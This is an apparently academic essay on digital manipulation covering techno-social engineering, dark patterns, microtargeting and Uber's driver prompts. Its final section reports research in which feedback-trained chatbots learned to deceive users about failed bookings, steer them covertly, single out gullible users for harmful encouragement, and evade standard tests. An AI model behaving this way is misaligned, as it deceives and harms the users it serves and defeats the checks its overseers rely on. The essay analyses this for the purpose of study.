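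Frischmann and Selinger assume for the sake of argument that the terms are fair, and object to what the design does to people's habits. Contract law is supposed to let people bind themselves by their own decisions, but here it trains them to agree without deciding anything. They compare the designers to Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch around 1900 and prescribed their movements to make them more productive. Web designers likewise try to reduce the time and effort users spend before clicking. The comparison is partly a guess, because Frischmann and Selinger found few published studies of how designers developed these screens. They do not claim that anyone set out to train users.

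The law could have led to a different design. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court considered a website whose only notice of its licence terms was below the download button, where users had to scroll to see it. The court held that users could not reasonably have known about the terms. Designers responded by making the notice more conspicuous, which did not make anyone more likely to read the terms.

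One could object that hardly anyone reads an insurance policy either. Frischmann and Selinger answer that people who buy insurance at least think about the price. Many online services cost no money, and what the user gives up in exchange, largely her data, is described only in the terms she skips. This answer is good for free services but weaker for paid ones.

Some people say they click "I agree" quickly because they trust journalists and courts to catch outrageous terms. Frischmann and Selinger doubt that most of these people ever decided on this strategy, since they can't remember doing so. But a policy can be sensible even if people don't remember adopting it. Hardly anyone remembers deciding to trust tap water, yet most people would stop drinking it if it turned brown. It matters more whether people who click "I agree" would stop if they had good reason to.

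### The two-step test

Frischmann and Selinger offer a test for such cases, inspired by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and try to tell which was which. If the judge couldn't, the machine might deserve to be called intelligent. Frischmann and Selinger are interested in the opposite case, in which people become hard to distinguish from simple machines, meaning machines that are programmed and fully predictable. Their test has two steps:

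1. Find out, by a real experiment or a thought experiment, whether people in some setting behave like simple machines, so that machines could replace them without any significant loss. If they do, this is a yellow light, a reason to pause and look more closely.
2. Judge whether the setting is harming them. If it is, the light turns red, and one should work out how deep the problem goes and consider alternatives. If it isn't, the light turns green.

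Frischmann and Selinger are more concerned about settings in which people stop using common sense than about machine-like behavior, which is not in itself a fault. Someone who multiplies as reliably as a calculator, for example, has lost nothing that matters about being human.

We can apply the test to online contracts by imagining that a few lines of code replace the user and click "I agree" whenever the button appears. The company could not tell the difference. We could also run an experiment in which half the users get ordinary terms and the other half get terms with a ruinous clause. If both groups click equally fast, the terms make no difference to what they do, and the result is a yellow light, a signal for caution.

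A person who clicks through the terms of a weather app saves time and probably loses nothing. Frischmann allowed in 2016 that one might even call the design humanising, because it frees people for better things than reading contracts, but he took no side. The design would be a serious concern if the habit spread, for example if people who had clicked through hundreds of these screens also stopped reading loan agreements or consent forms for surgery. Frischmann believes that such habits do carry over to similar technology, but he concedes that his evidence is "anecdote and informal surveys of students and audiences". For now, that is enough to justify caution but not to condemn the design.

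The test can reveal a problem that nobody intended or hid and that no user has complained about. It also doesn't depend on people's reports of whether they feel free. Frischmann distrusts such reports because a well-designed environment may make people feel they have chosen deliberately when they haven't.

But predictability is a poor sign that something is wrong. A vegetarian refuses steak every time, yet she is still responding to reasons, because she would eat the steak if she learned that it was made of mushrooms. The person who clicks "I agree" would click whatever the terms were. The first step is therefore more useful if the tester looks for people who no longer respond to relevant changes, not simply people whose behaviour is easy to predict.

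Even with this change, the test would miss most of the manipulation that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe. The girl who buys the face cream may compare prices and read reviews first. The woman whose friends planted articles about alcohol thinks about what she has read. Neither behaves like a simple machine, so the test would not produce a yellow light in either case.

The second step also gives no way to measure harm, so whoever carries it out must already have a view about which human capacities matter and how much loss of them is acceptable. Frischmann and Selinger focus on thinking, relating to others and free will, but accept that other people might choose differently.

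### A world built for happiness

Would anything be wrong with an engineered environment that made people very happy? In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked, and asked whether she would plug in for life. He thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger alter the experience machine thought experiment so that life on the machine would feel exactly like the life the person would have had anyway. A hedonist, who thinks that only the feel of a life matters, should be indifferent between the two. They suspect that few people would be, and that most people who learned they were already on the machine would refuse to leave it for an identical life outside. In their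 view, people in both situations are betting on the free will they believe they already have. A simpler explanation is that people prefer to keep what they have.

In Frischmann and Selinger's own thought experiment, the Experience Machine n.0, sensors and automated systems cover the whole Earth and give every human being as much happiness as possible over a lifetime, at the lowest social cost. Nobody can choose whether to enter, because there is nowhere else to live, so the choice is whether to build it. In the earlier essay *Utopia?*, they had explained that companies could create such a world just by continuing to build and connect smart systems that work as promised, without conscious machines enslaving humanity.

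Much of the trouble comes from requiring the system to use as little time, effort and other resources as possible. Learning, making decisions and getting to know people all take time and effort, so the system would cut them back wherever people could be just as happy without them. Happiness also depends on what people expect, and the easiest way to satisfy billions of people may be to teach them to want very little. Frischmann and Selinger admit that the system might instead produce a world of happy sages, if refined tastes brought enough happiness to justify the effort of developing them. But the system would still decide which tastes people had.

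Frischmann and Selinger put the case to Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, who replied that he was "a sufficiently hardcore hedonist" to regard democracy as only a means to an end. If we can really imagine optimum happiness for all sentient beings, for ever, he thinks it would be worth more than democracy, which has come nowhere near producing it. His condition is stricter than theirs because it includes animals. A machine that made every human being happy but left factory farms running would not meet it, though he would apparently accept a machine that did.

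Frischmann and Selinger base their answer on their pluralism about the good life. A world that nobody can leave would force hedonism on everyone, much as an authoritarian government might impose a state religion. They don't think a vote in favour of the machine would settle the matter either. Deferring to people's choices makes sense only if people have free will, and if they do, it seems wrong for them to deny it to their descendants.

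This doesn't refute Singer, who can say that pluralism is valuable only because it tends to make people happier. He could add that every generation is born into a world it didn't choose, and that many people are born into misery. In a footnote, Frischmann and Selinger concede that the choice might be very difficult if the only alternative to the machine were the world as it is now, but they insist that we can build something better than either.

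They could also argue that Singer may be wrong that happiness is all that matters. He stipulates that the machine produces optimum happiness, but this doesn't show that nothing else is worth having. Today people can argue about the question, try living in other ways and change their minds. If a system had shaped everyone's tastes and beliefs to fit one answer, nobody could discover that the answer was mistaken.

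### The two freedoms

The Experience Machine n.0 is the extreme case of engineered determinism. Frischmann and Selinger are worried only about surroundings that people have built. They don't claim that earlier causes fix everything that happens, which is what philosophers usually mean by "determinism". They use "free will" to mean a person's ability, in her actual situation, to reflect on and determine her own beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. Surroundings can strengthen or weaken this ability whether or not determinism in the usual sense is true.

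They end their book by calling for two freedoms, which they define as follows:

- The freedom to be off is "freedom from programming, conditioning, and control engineered by others".
- Freedom from engineered determinism is "freedom of will and practical agency".

They do not spell out what the negative and positive sides of each freedom are, but their own examples suggest an answer.

A student has the negative side of the freedom to be off if nobody makes her wear a tracker or penalises her for taking it off, and the positive side if she can actually live without one. If her university, gym and insurer all let her refuse, but each offers an alternative so slow and awkward that almost nobody manages to use it, she has the negative side but no practical way of being off.

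A person is free from engineered determinism in the negative sense if nobody has arranged her surroundings so completely that they determine what she will want and do. The positive sense requires that she have the ability and opportunity to form and revise her own aims. A driver whose navigation app lets her ignore its directions is free to take another route, but if she has never learned to find her way, she will go where the app sends her.

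A person can have either freedom without the other. Someone who switches off every device at the weekend may still want exactly what using them all week has led her to want, while a person who is always connected may use tools that leave many decisions to her.

Neither freedom requires escaping all influence. Frischmann asks that people be free from techno-social engineering "at least, sometimes, for some meaningful portion of our lives". In a piece for Stanford CIS (2018), he argues that people must engineer environments that sustain the freedom to be off, and that even a Luddite needn't give up digital technology all at once. A town that keeps a staffed counter open for people without smartphones is also shaping its residents' lives. So Frischmann and Selinger can't object to engineering as such, but they can object when it leaves people unable to question or change how it has shaped them.

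### A harm without a manipulator

On the hidden-influence account, a manipulator intentionally conceals an influence on someone's decision. The harm that concerns Frischmann and Selinger doesn't require any of this. Oral Roberts University concealed nothing, and a designer who shortens the path to a button may only want to save users a moment. We also can't point to a particular decision that went wrong, because each click was reasonable when the person made it. Frischmann compares the process to the myth of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. He admits that the comparison breaks down, because there may be no single person controlling the process.

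In the case of the face cream, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would look at the one advertisement and whether its timing was hidden. On Frischmann and Selinger's approach, we would ask what happens to a girl who sees something to buy every time she is unhappy, until feeling low is enough to make her open a shopping app. This could happen even if each advertisement carried an honest label explaining why she was seeing it, because the label would remove the hidden influence but not the habit. On the other hand, a friend who lies to her once has manipulated her without changing her environment.

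Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are right that the concept of techno-social engineering is "too big to wield surgically" when judging a single practice. Engineered determinism is a narrower concept, and it describes something clearly bad. But nobody lives in a fully determined world, and Frischmann acknowledges that it is hard to know when an environment has gone too far.

Still, some problems are too broad for a precise concept to capture. A school board that examines each new device separately may approve them all without anyone deciding whether children should grow up under constant monitoring. The broader concept is useful to people who make decisions of that kind, including those who buy technology for schools or write the rules of contract law, because it gives them a reason to consider many practices together. A regulator still needs a more precise concept to decide which practices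 to stop.

Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, objects to the image of a slippery slope. He thinks it hides who is acting and who profits, and makes people forget that they can resist. In his view, technology companies deliberately build new "paths of least resistance" to enrich their owners. This is partly unfair, because Frischmann and Selinger describe forces that can slow the slide, such as public debate and cultural resistance, and they insist that other paths exist. But they also write that "we herd ourselves", which spreads the blame too evenly. Even if no one directs the whole process, a six-year-old who is thrilled with his new watch is much less responsible for the result than the officials who chose it or the company that sold it.

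Riggio also finds that the book doesn't explain why people regard a contract as binding when they have no idea what is in it. This gap matters because, if consent requires some knowledge of the terms, a click is a doubtful basis for an obligation, whether or not clicking also trains people to behave like machines.

Ignas Kalpokas, who reviewed the book for the LSE, finds the "new humanism" it calls for abstract and underdeveloped. He thinks the book could reasonably be called alarmist or not, but leans towards saying it isn't. Frischmann and Selinger show convincingly that people accept monitoring and contracts in small steps without considering where the steps lead. They have much less evidence that these steps are weakening people's ability to think for themselves. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over years and see whether those who lived with more of this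 technology became worse at deciding without it.

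## How digital platforms find and exploit weaknesses

People usually hide their weaknesses, sometimes even from themselves. The philosopher Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that this is one reason manipulators so often resort to deception, since few people know many others well enough to exploit their weaknesses. Susser and colleagues think information technology has removed this limit. Companies collect data that reveal people's weaknesses, and they can change what each person sees on a screen and when. People also soon stop paying attention to technology they use every day.

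### What the data give away

People hand over some data knowingly, such as the photographs they post. They produce much more without meaning to, because a website can record how long they looked at a page, where they were and what they almost bought. Staying off social media protects them only partly. Uber drivers reveal their habits by working, and Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of people who never took its quiz, because their friends had.

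Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, explains how a firm could find weaknesses in such records. He starts from "market manipulation", a term that Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined in 1999 for the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' thinking. A price of $9.99 is a simple example, since buyers tend to see it as closer to $9 than to $10. Psychologists discovered such biases slowly, by guessing at one and then testing it in an experiment. A firm with records of millions of sales can work backwards:

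1. It looks for occasions when customers behaved unusually and the firm profited.
2. It finds out what those occasions had in common, such as the time of day, the place or the colour of the web page.
3. It waits for the same circumstances to recur, and makes its offer then.

A firm can exploit a pattern in people's behaviour without knowing why it exists. In Calo's invented example, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and a jeweller can profit from this.

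But a profitable pattern is not always a weakness. People might pay more for candles after a power cut, and with good reason. Calo admits that it would be hard to work out what is rational for each customer, since a young investor may sensibly take risks that an older one should avoid. A firm can learn from its records when a customer is likely to pay, but it can't so easily learn whether she would stand by the purchase on reflection.

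Firms can also get people to reveal more about themselves. In experiments that Calo describes, people admitted more bad behaviour on a website that looked casual than on one that looked formal, and disclosed more when they seemed to have more control over their information. They were also more willing to answer a computer's personal question if it first displayed a fact about itself, such as its year of manufacture. A firm could use what it learns to design questions that draw out still more, which Calo calls "disclosure ratcheting".

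### Shared and personal weaknesses

Everyone has some vulnerabilities simply because they have a body. Others depend on a person's circumstances, and Susser and colleagues divide these into structural and individual ones. Structural vulnerabilities come from belonging to a group, such as people who are poor or who face discrimination. Individual vulnerabilities come from a person's own history, personality or habits. A lender who advertises expensive loans to a poor man on the day he loses his job exploits both kinds. Structural vulnerabilities can also expose individual ones. Susser and colleagues point out that many communities of colour in the United States are under closer surveillance than white ones, so more information is available about their residents' individual weaknesses.

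Calo thinks vulnerability also varies from hour to hour. A woman who shops carefully in the morning may give in easily after a long day at work, and a firm could count the decisions she makes on her phone and approach her when she is worn out. Calo based this example on research that treated willpower as a limited store that people use up. That research now looks doubtful, because when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment of this kind in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, they found almost no effect. His broader point doesn't depend on that theory, since people clearly make some decisions worse when they are tired, frightened or in a hurry.

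Calo is wary of objecting to such practices on grounds of autonomy. He says that philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, and that not every impulse purchase threatens it. He would rather ask whether a firm has led a consumer to act against her self-interest, which he thinks is easier to measure. But to measure this, we would have to know what she would choose if she were thinking clearly about what she cares about, and that is close to what we need to know to apply the authenticity condition.

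Targeting makes manipulation worse mainly by making it more effective. A television advertiser has to pick one message for everybody and loses the viewers it doesn't suit. A good salesman can adapt to each customer, but he knows only what he can see and hear, and he can't rebuild the shop for each one. Calo thinks digital firms can combine the salesman's personal approach with the scale of television.

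Targeting also makes manipulation harder for other people to notice. Parents and journalists can see a billboard that plays on girls' shame about their skin, and they can complain about it. When the same message appears only on one girl's phone, just after she has deleted a photograph, probably nobody else will know about it.

### Screens that change for each user

Companies often find out what works by A/B testing. They randomly show each user either the existing version of a page or an altered one, and keep whichever version brings in more clicks or sales. A large website can test thousands of customers at once without telling them. In 2012 Adam Kramer, a researcher at Facebook, and two colleagues altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread from one person to another. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote about one fewer cheerful word per thousand in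 their own posts.

The next step is to find out what works on each person. Some people like to buy what everyone else is buying, while others react to the fear of missing out. Calo describes research on "persuasion profiling", in which a company learns which kind of person a customer is and changes the advertisement to match. It would tell the first kind that a toothpaste is a "best selling" brand, and the second kind that the offer lasts "while supplies last". Both statements may be true, but neither customer knows that the company chose the wording because of how she tends to react.

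Companies can also choose when to reach people, because most people carry a phone all day, whereas a shop has to wait for customers to come in. Calo mentions a marketing study that purported to show that women feel least attractive on Monday mornings, and advised companies to concentrate on such "prime vulnerability moments" to sell beauty products. He imagines a doughnut shop that texts a man who is trying to lose weight when he is least able to resist.

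The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave such systems their best-known name in *'Hypernudge'* (2016). She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The speed hump is an ordinary nudge that is the same for everyone, so it slows down an ambulance as much as a car. Google Maps also leaves the driver free to choose, but if she ignores a suggested turn, the app calculates a new route from her position and the current traffic. Yeung calls this a hypernudge because the software keeps revising the choices it presents in response to what the user does and to patterns among millions of other users. It also sends data back to the company, which can use them for other purposes.

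A hypernudge reaches far more people than a speed hump, which affects only a car or two at a time. Facebook can influence millions of users with a single software change. Even an effect as small as the one Kramer found could therefore matter, at least if it involved something more important than the use of cheerful words.

Susser and colleagues write that hypernudges are hidden and exploit individual vulnerabilities, but this doesn't fit Yeung's own example of Google Maps. A driver who uses the app knows what it is for, and following its advice gets her home sooner. The company would manipulate her if it secretly sent her past a restaurant that had paid for the detour. The technology would be the same in both cases, so calling something a hypernudge doesn't settle whether it is manipulation.

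### Technology that people stop noticing

Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology is so useful to manipulators because it is already "in a real sense, hidden". Drawing on the philosopher Don Ihde, they compare it to glasses, which people forget they are wearing until the lenses get dirty. Once people are used to a phone, they focus on the messages and pictures on it and hardly notice how somebody has arranged them.

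This is true, but it isn't the sense of "hidden" that their definition requires. People stop noticing their glasses because the glasses work well, not because the optician is hiding anything. Similarly, a designer may make an app easy to use without wanting to conceal any influence. A user can also look at the layout of a familiar page whenever she likes, so the layout isn't hidden under the shorter paper's stricter test. But she can't tell by looking why the company showed this version of the page to her and not to someone else. Habit makes her less likely to ask, but she can't find out because the company doesn't disclose its methods.

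### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

Susser and colleagues apply their three marks of a manipulative practice to three companies. Some entries in the table state explicitly what Susser and colleagues only imply.

| Practice | Hidden? | Exploits a weakness? | Targeted? | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: advertisements for teenagers who feel insecure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulative, if Facebook did it |
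| Cambridge Analytica: political messages matched to personality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulative, with unknown effect |
| Uber: maps that mix current and predicted demand | Yes | Yes, drivers' lack of information | Not especially | Manipulative |
| Uber: lining up the next ride automatically | No | Yes | No | Not obviously manipulative |
| Uber: prompts to stay online | No | Yes | Not much | Not manipulative |

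They consider the Facebook case the clearest and call the practice "manipulative beyond any doubt". Few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular advertisement at that moment, and the strategy would work by using their unhappiness. It is uncertain whether this ever happened, and Facebook denies that it did.

They think we know that Cambridge Analytica matched messages to voters' personalities, but not whether this worked. The first claim is less certain than they suggest, because it rests largely on the firm's own account. The UK's Information Commissioner, who finished investigating in 2020, found that the firm's methods were mostly well known and widely available, and that some of its own staff were sceptical of them. This makes it harder to call the practice manipulative, because a practice is manipulative only if a reasonable person should expect it to work. If matching messages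 to personality did nothing, nobody should have expected it to manipulate voters, however much the firm wanted it to. Calling it manipulative therefore requires some evidence that the method can work, though a firm that sends messages to millions of people needs to affect only a few of them.

Uber is the hardest case because its interests and its drivers' interests partly conflict. Drivers earn more per ride when few of them are on the road and prices surge, while Uber wants plenty of drivers so that passengers get quick, cheap rides. It treats drivers as independent contractors, so it can't order them to work longer. In 2017 the journalist Noam Scheiber described in the *New York Times* how the company influenced them instead.

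The maps mislead drivers about where passengers are. A driver who goes to a busy-looking area may find that the demand was only a forecast, which Calo and the researcher Alex Rosenblat liken to a "bait and switch". In their paper's abstract, they more cautiously cite preliminary evidence that such firms use their data and control over the app to mislead or disadvantage people.

Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, so stopping takes more effort than continuing. After complaints, Uber let drivers switch the feature off, but it came back on after breaks. Susser and colleagues think the queue pressures drivers without tricking them, since drivers can see what is happening. They add that there may be other reasons to object to it.

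Susser and colleagues say much the same about the prompts Uber shows drivers who try to log off, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure is arbitrary, and Uber is using people's wish to reach a goal once they are close to it. They say the prompts would be worrying if Uber secretly matched the goals to a driver's unpaid bills and sent them when she was desperate.

I think this conclusion is premature. A driver knows that Uber wants her to keep driving, but she may not know that the company picked $330 only because she was close to it. If a warning is open because a smoker correctly guesses its purpose, then a driver's wrong guess about why a target matters should count towards the prompt being hidden. How many drivers guess wrong is a factual question, which Susser and colleagues answer only with "likely".

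They also report, without judging it, that Uber staff sometimes adopted female personas in messages to drivers, most of whom are men, because research suggested that men would respond better. This practice is clearly manipulative, because the staff tried to influence drivers' work by giving them a false belief about who was writing to them.

### Disguised advertisements and bad hours

An advertisement can be manipulative without being targeted, even if the advertiser knows nothing about the people who see it. Susser and colleagues call native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, "a kind of Trojan horse". It is manipulative because readers rely on the difference between news and advertising, and the imitation is meant to make that difference hard to see. A "sponsored" label helps only if people notice it, and an advertiser who makes the label as faint as the rules allow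 is still trying to hide that the content is an advertisement.

Timing can also disguise exploitation, though less obviously. A psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of depression at the hours when they feel worst could defend the timing in a way the face cream company cannot, by saying that these are the people who need him and that they need him most at those hours.

Part of this defence is sound. Many search engines display a crisis line number when someone searches for suicide methods, and this seems entirely right. It isn't manipulation, because the person can see that the search prompted the message. The psychiatrist's patients can't see that anyone has inferred their illness from their behaviour, or that he chose the hour because their judgement might be poor. He could easily be more open by advertising to people who search for help with depression. If he avoids this because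 fewer people would book, he is relying on what they don't know. A charity that used the same secret method to offer free help would also be manipulating people on this account, though it would have a much stronger case that the benefit outweighs the harm.

### Whether the methods work

The best-known evidence for personality targeting is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz and three colleagues, who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers chose people who had "liked" pages that tend to appeal to, for example, extraverts or introverts. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, women saw an advertisement written for either extraverts or introverts. The introverts' version included the line "Beauty doesn't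 have to shout". Women whose advertisement matched their supposed personality were about 50 per cent more likely to buy something.

The campaign reached about 3.1 million women but led to only 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 women. If matched and mismatched advertisements reached similar numbers, the difference between them was about 80 sales. That may well be worthwhile for a retailer, but it is far from controlling people's minds.

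Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the comparison wasn't a proper experiment because Matz and her colleagues didn't assign women to advertisements at random. Facebook's software selected who in each audience saw which advertisement, favoring people likely to respond. The matched advertisements might therefore have reached readier buyers and sold more even if matching had no effect. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain the same pattern across their studies. Later work by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz, *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (2025), lends support to the objection. It shows that even the comparison tools that platforms offer advertisers can mix up the effect of an advertisement with the effect of who saw it.

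Even if the result is correct, it is weak evidence of manipulation in the narrower sense. Being introverted is not a weakness, and a shop that shows quiet people a quiet advertisement may only be catering to their taste. To support the worry about unhappy teenagers, an experiment would have to compare how well the same advertisement works when viewers feel good and when they feel bad, and few firms would publish such an experiment.

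In a more recent field experiment, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the vote. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or political knowledge. This should make us doubt large claims about Cambridge Analytica's work on the 2016 election. It doesn't rule out that a few well-aimed messages moved a few voters, since most of the presidential advertisements in the study went to a party's own supporters.

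There is better evidence that the order of posts in a feed can change opinions. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological feed or one arranged by the company's algorithm. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and had moved towards conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Their party allegiance did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, apparently because they had begun following conservative activists and continued to.

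This is a hypernudge in Yeung's sense, and it had a lasting effect that users could hardly have traced. But we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone at X meant to change users' opinions or only to keep users on the site, so it can't show that this was manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

### Dark patterns in plain sight

The evidence is strongest for dark patterns, which are much cruder than personality targeting. They are designs that lead users to do what suits the company, often against their own interests. The designer Harry Brignull popularised the term. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested several dark patterns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They surveyed more than 1,700 American adults about privacy, then told them they had been signed up for a paid data protection plan that was free at first, and that they could decline it. Participants didn't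 know that the plan was fictitious.

One group could simply accept or decline, and 11 per cent accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which offered a choice between accepting, marked as "recommended", and "other options". Anyone who still tried to decline had to say that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. In this group, 26 per cent accepted. A third group also had to wait for a timer on screens of information about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 42 per cent accepted.

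The results complicate both sides of the dispute about hiddenness. The aggressive design made people angry and the mild one didn't, which supports Susser and colleagues' view that people can respond to influence they notice. Yet the aggressive design also got the most people to accept, so noticing the pressure didn't protect many of them from it. The confusing question may explain part of the difference.

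In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way were especially effective. The first two clearly fit the hidden-influence account, because a company that puts the price in small grey print, or words a question so that "no" means "yes", is trying to keep people from understanding what they are agreeing to.

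Platforms can also influence users by putting obstacles in their way. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Amazon's old procedure for cancelling a Prime subscription took customers through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Staff called it "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon settled a wider FTC case about Prime for $2.5 billion in 2025. Customers going through the procedure know that Amazon doesn't want them to leave. Because nothing about this is hidden, it is not manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition. They accept this kind of result, and note that some dark patterns openly inconvenience users instead of concealing their purpose.

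It isn't coercion either, because the customer can still cancel. Like the manager who offers overtime pay, Amazon openly changed people's options, here by making it more tiresome to leave, so the scheme would count this as persuasion. That is a strange result, because nobody would say that Amazon persuaded its customers to stay.

Susser and colleagues could reply that persuasion must offer people something in return, and that they never meant their three kinds of influence to cover everything. This is reasonable, but it means that an influence can be wrong without being persuasion, coercion or manipulation. They could also say that such a company secretly counts on customers putting off cancelling and then forgetting. That may be true of a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, because people tend to overestimate how well they will remember to cancel. It is much less true of someone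 who is trying to cancel now and gives up on the fourth page. Her complaint that the company wasted her time to keep her money does not depend on anyone having deceived her.

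## Whether an AI system can manipulate without anyone intending it

A woman asks a chatbot to book her a flight to New York. The chatbot tries, but the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. Instead of telling her, the chatbot asks whether she is sure she wants to go there in this weather. She thinks about it and stays at home.

Suppose a chatbot fails to make a booking, hides this from the user, and makes a remark about the weather that encourages her to stay at home. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a language model that behaved like this towards simulated users. A real user wouldn't know why the chatbot had mentioned the weather. But nobody wanted her to stay at home or decided to hide the failed booking from her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold that a manipulator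 must intend the influence to be hidden, so on their definition she hasn't been manipulated, any more than a shopper who spends more because the sun is out. That seems wrong, since the chatbot mentioned the weather because such remarks had worked on users before, whereas the sun doesn't shine because of its effect on shoppers.

### How training on approval leads to covert steering

Companies usually train chatbots on ratings from people they pay. Ratings from customers, such as a thumbs up, cost nothing and show what keeps customers satisfied, so companies have a reason to train on those too. Williams and colleagues tested what could happen if they did. A second language model played the users and supplied the ratings, and the training went as follows:

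1. The chatbot talks to many users. Its answers to similar requests differ a little by chance.
2. The users rate the answers.
3. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that users liked, and less likely to give the kinds they disliked.
4. The new version talks to users, and the cycle starts again from the answers that did best.

The simulated users disliked hearing about booking errors, and they couldn't see whether a booking had gone through. An answer that left out the error therefore tended to get a better rating than an honest one. The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost every setting, but within a few rounds it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, or discouraging them from taking the trip.

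In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Only 2 per cent of them rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them, and the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

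Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

These results show that covert steering can arise without a plan, but not how often it happens in products people use. Software simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They reply that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough to produce the steering. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters. Williams and colleagues trained models that were small by today's standards, but they expect better training methods to make the problem worse.

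In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) treat both training and deliberate instructions as sources of manipulation. They note that users may take manipulation from either source for helpful, personal advice.

### Looking for the intention in the company

One way to save the hidden-influence account is to say that the company is the manipulator. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute an intention to a chatbot, based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or on the effects that somebody could have foreseen.

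The designers' aims are often innocent. Pepp and colleagues discuss this problem in *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, and in a shorter version, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024). They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing extremist videos and gun advertisements, even to users who find the videos repulsive but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this and wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

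If, however, a manager learns that the booking chatbot discourages people from taking their trips and leaves it running because ratings have gone up, the company is then knowingly hiding something from its customers for its own benefit. That is close enough to intending to manipulate them. But if a company counts as a manipulator only when it knows what its chatbot is doing, it has a reason not to check.

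Asking what the company could have foreseen removes that reason, but this is a test for negligence. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is to blame for the injury, but he hasn't attacked the cyclist. Similarly, a careless company may be responsible for what its chatbot does without having manipulated anyone in Susser and colleagues' sense.

Their idea of a manipulative practice, which depends on what a reasonable person should expect, doesn't cover hidden steering that nobody intends. After the work of Williams and colleagues, a reasonable person might well expect training on approval to result in some steering of this kind. But if manipulation requires an intention, such steering is not manipulation, however predictable it is.

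### Conduct that fits an incentive

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) look for something like an intention in the system itself, beginning with its incentives. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. A diagram of causes and effects can help identify these incentives. For example, if a video site's recommendations change what users like, and what users like affects how much they watch later, then a system rewarded for watching time has an incentive to change their tastes.

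A system might never act on an incentive, perhaps because it had too little training to discover it. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that a system has *intent* when we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about the system's mind, and that designers remain responsible for its safety. The condition excludes accidents, such as a system that tries sentences at random during training and happens to produce a manipulative one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) also uses intent to distinguish purposeful from incidental manipulation.

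Carroll and colleagues discuss Hal Ashton's definition of intent, which draws on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The booking chatbot could have admitted the error, and it got better ratings by not doing so. It is harder to know whether the chatbot foresaw anything. It may have predicted that talk of the weather would avoid a bad rating, or it may only have picked up a habit of changing the subject after an error.

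An experiment could help distinguish a system that plans for good ratings from one with a fixed habit. Suppose a user says at the start that she wants to hear about any problems and will give a good rating to a chatbot that reports them. The planning system should tell her about the error, while the one with a fixed habit would still ask about the weather. The therapy chatbot's different treatment of gullible users doesn't settle the question, because training could have produced that habit too.

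Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before they answered. The models nearly always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often wrote that they would manipulate the user for the user's own good. This written reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

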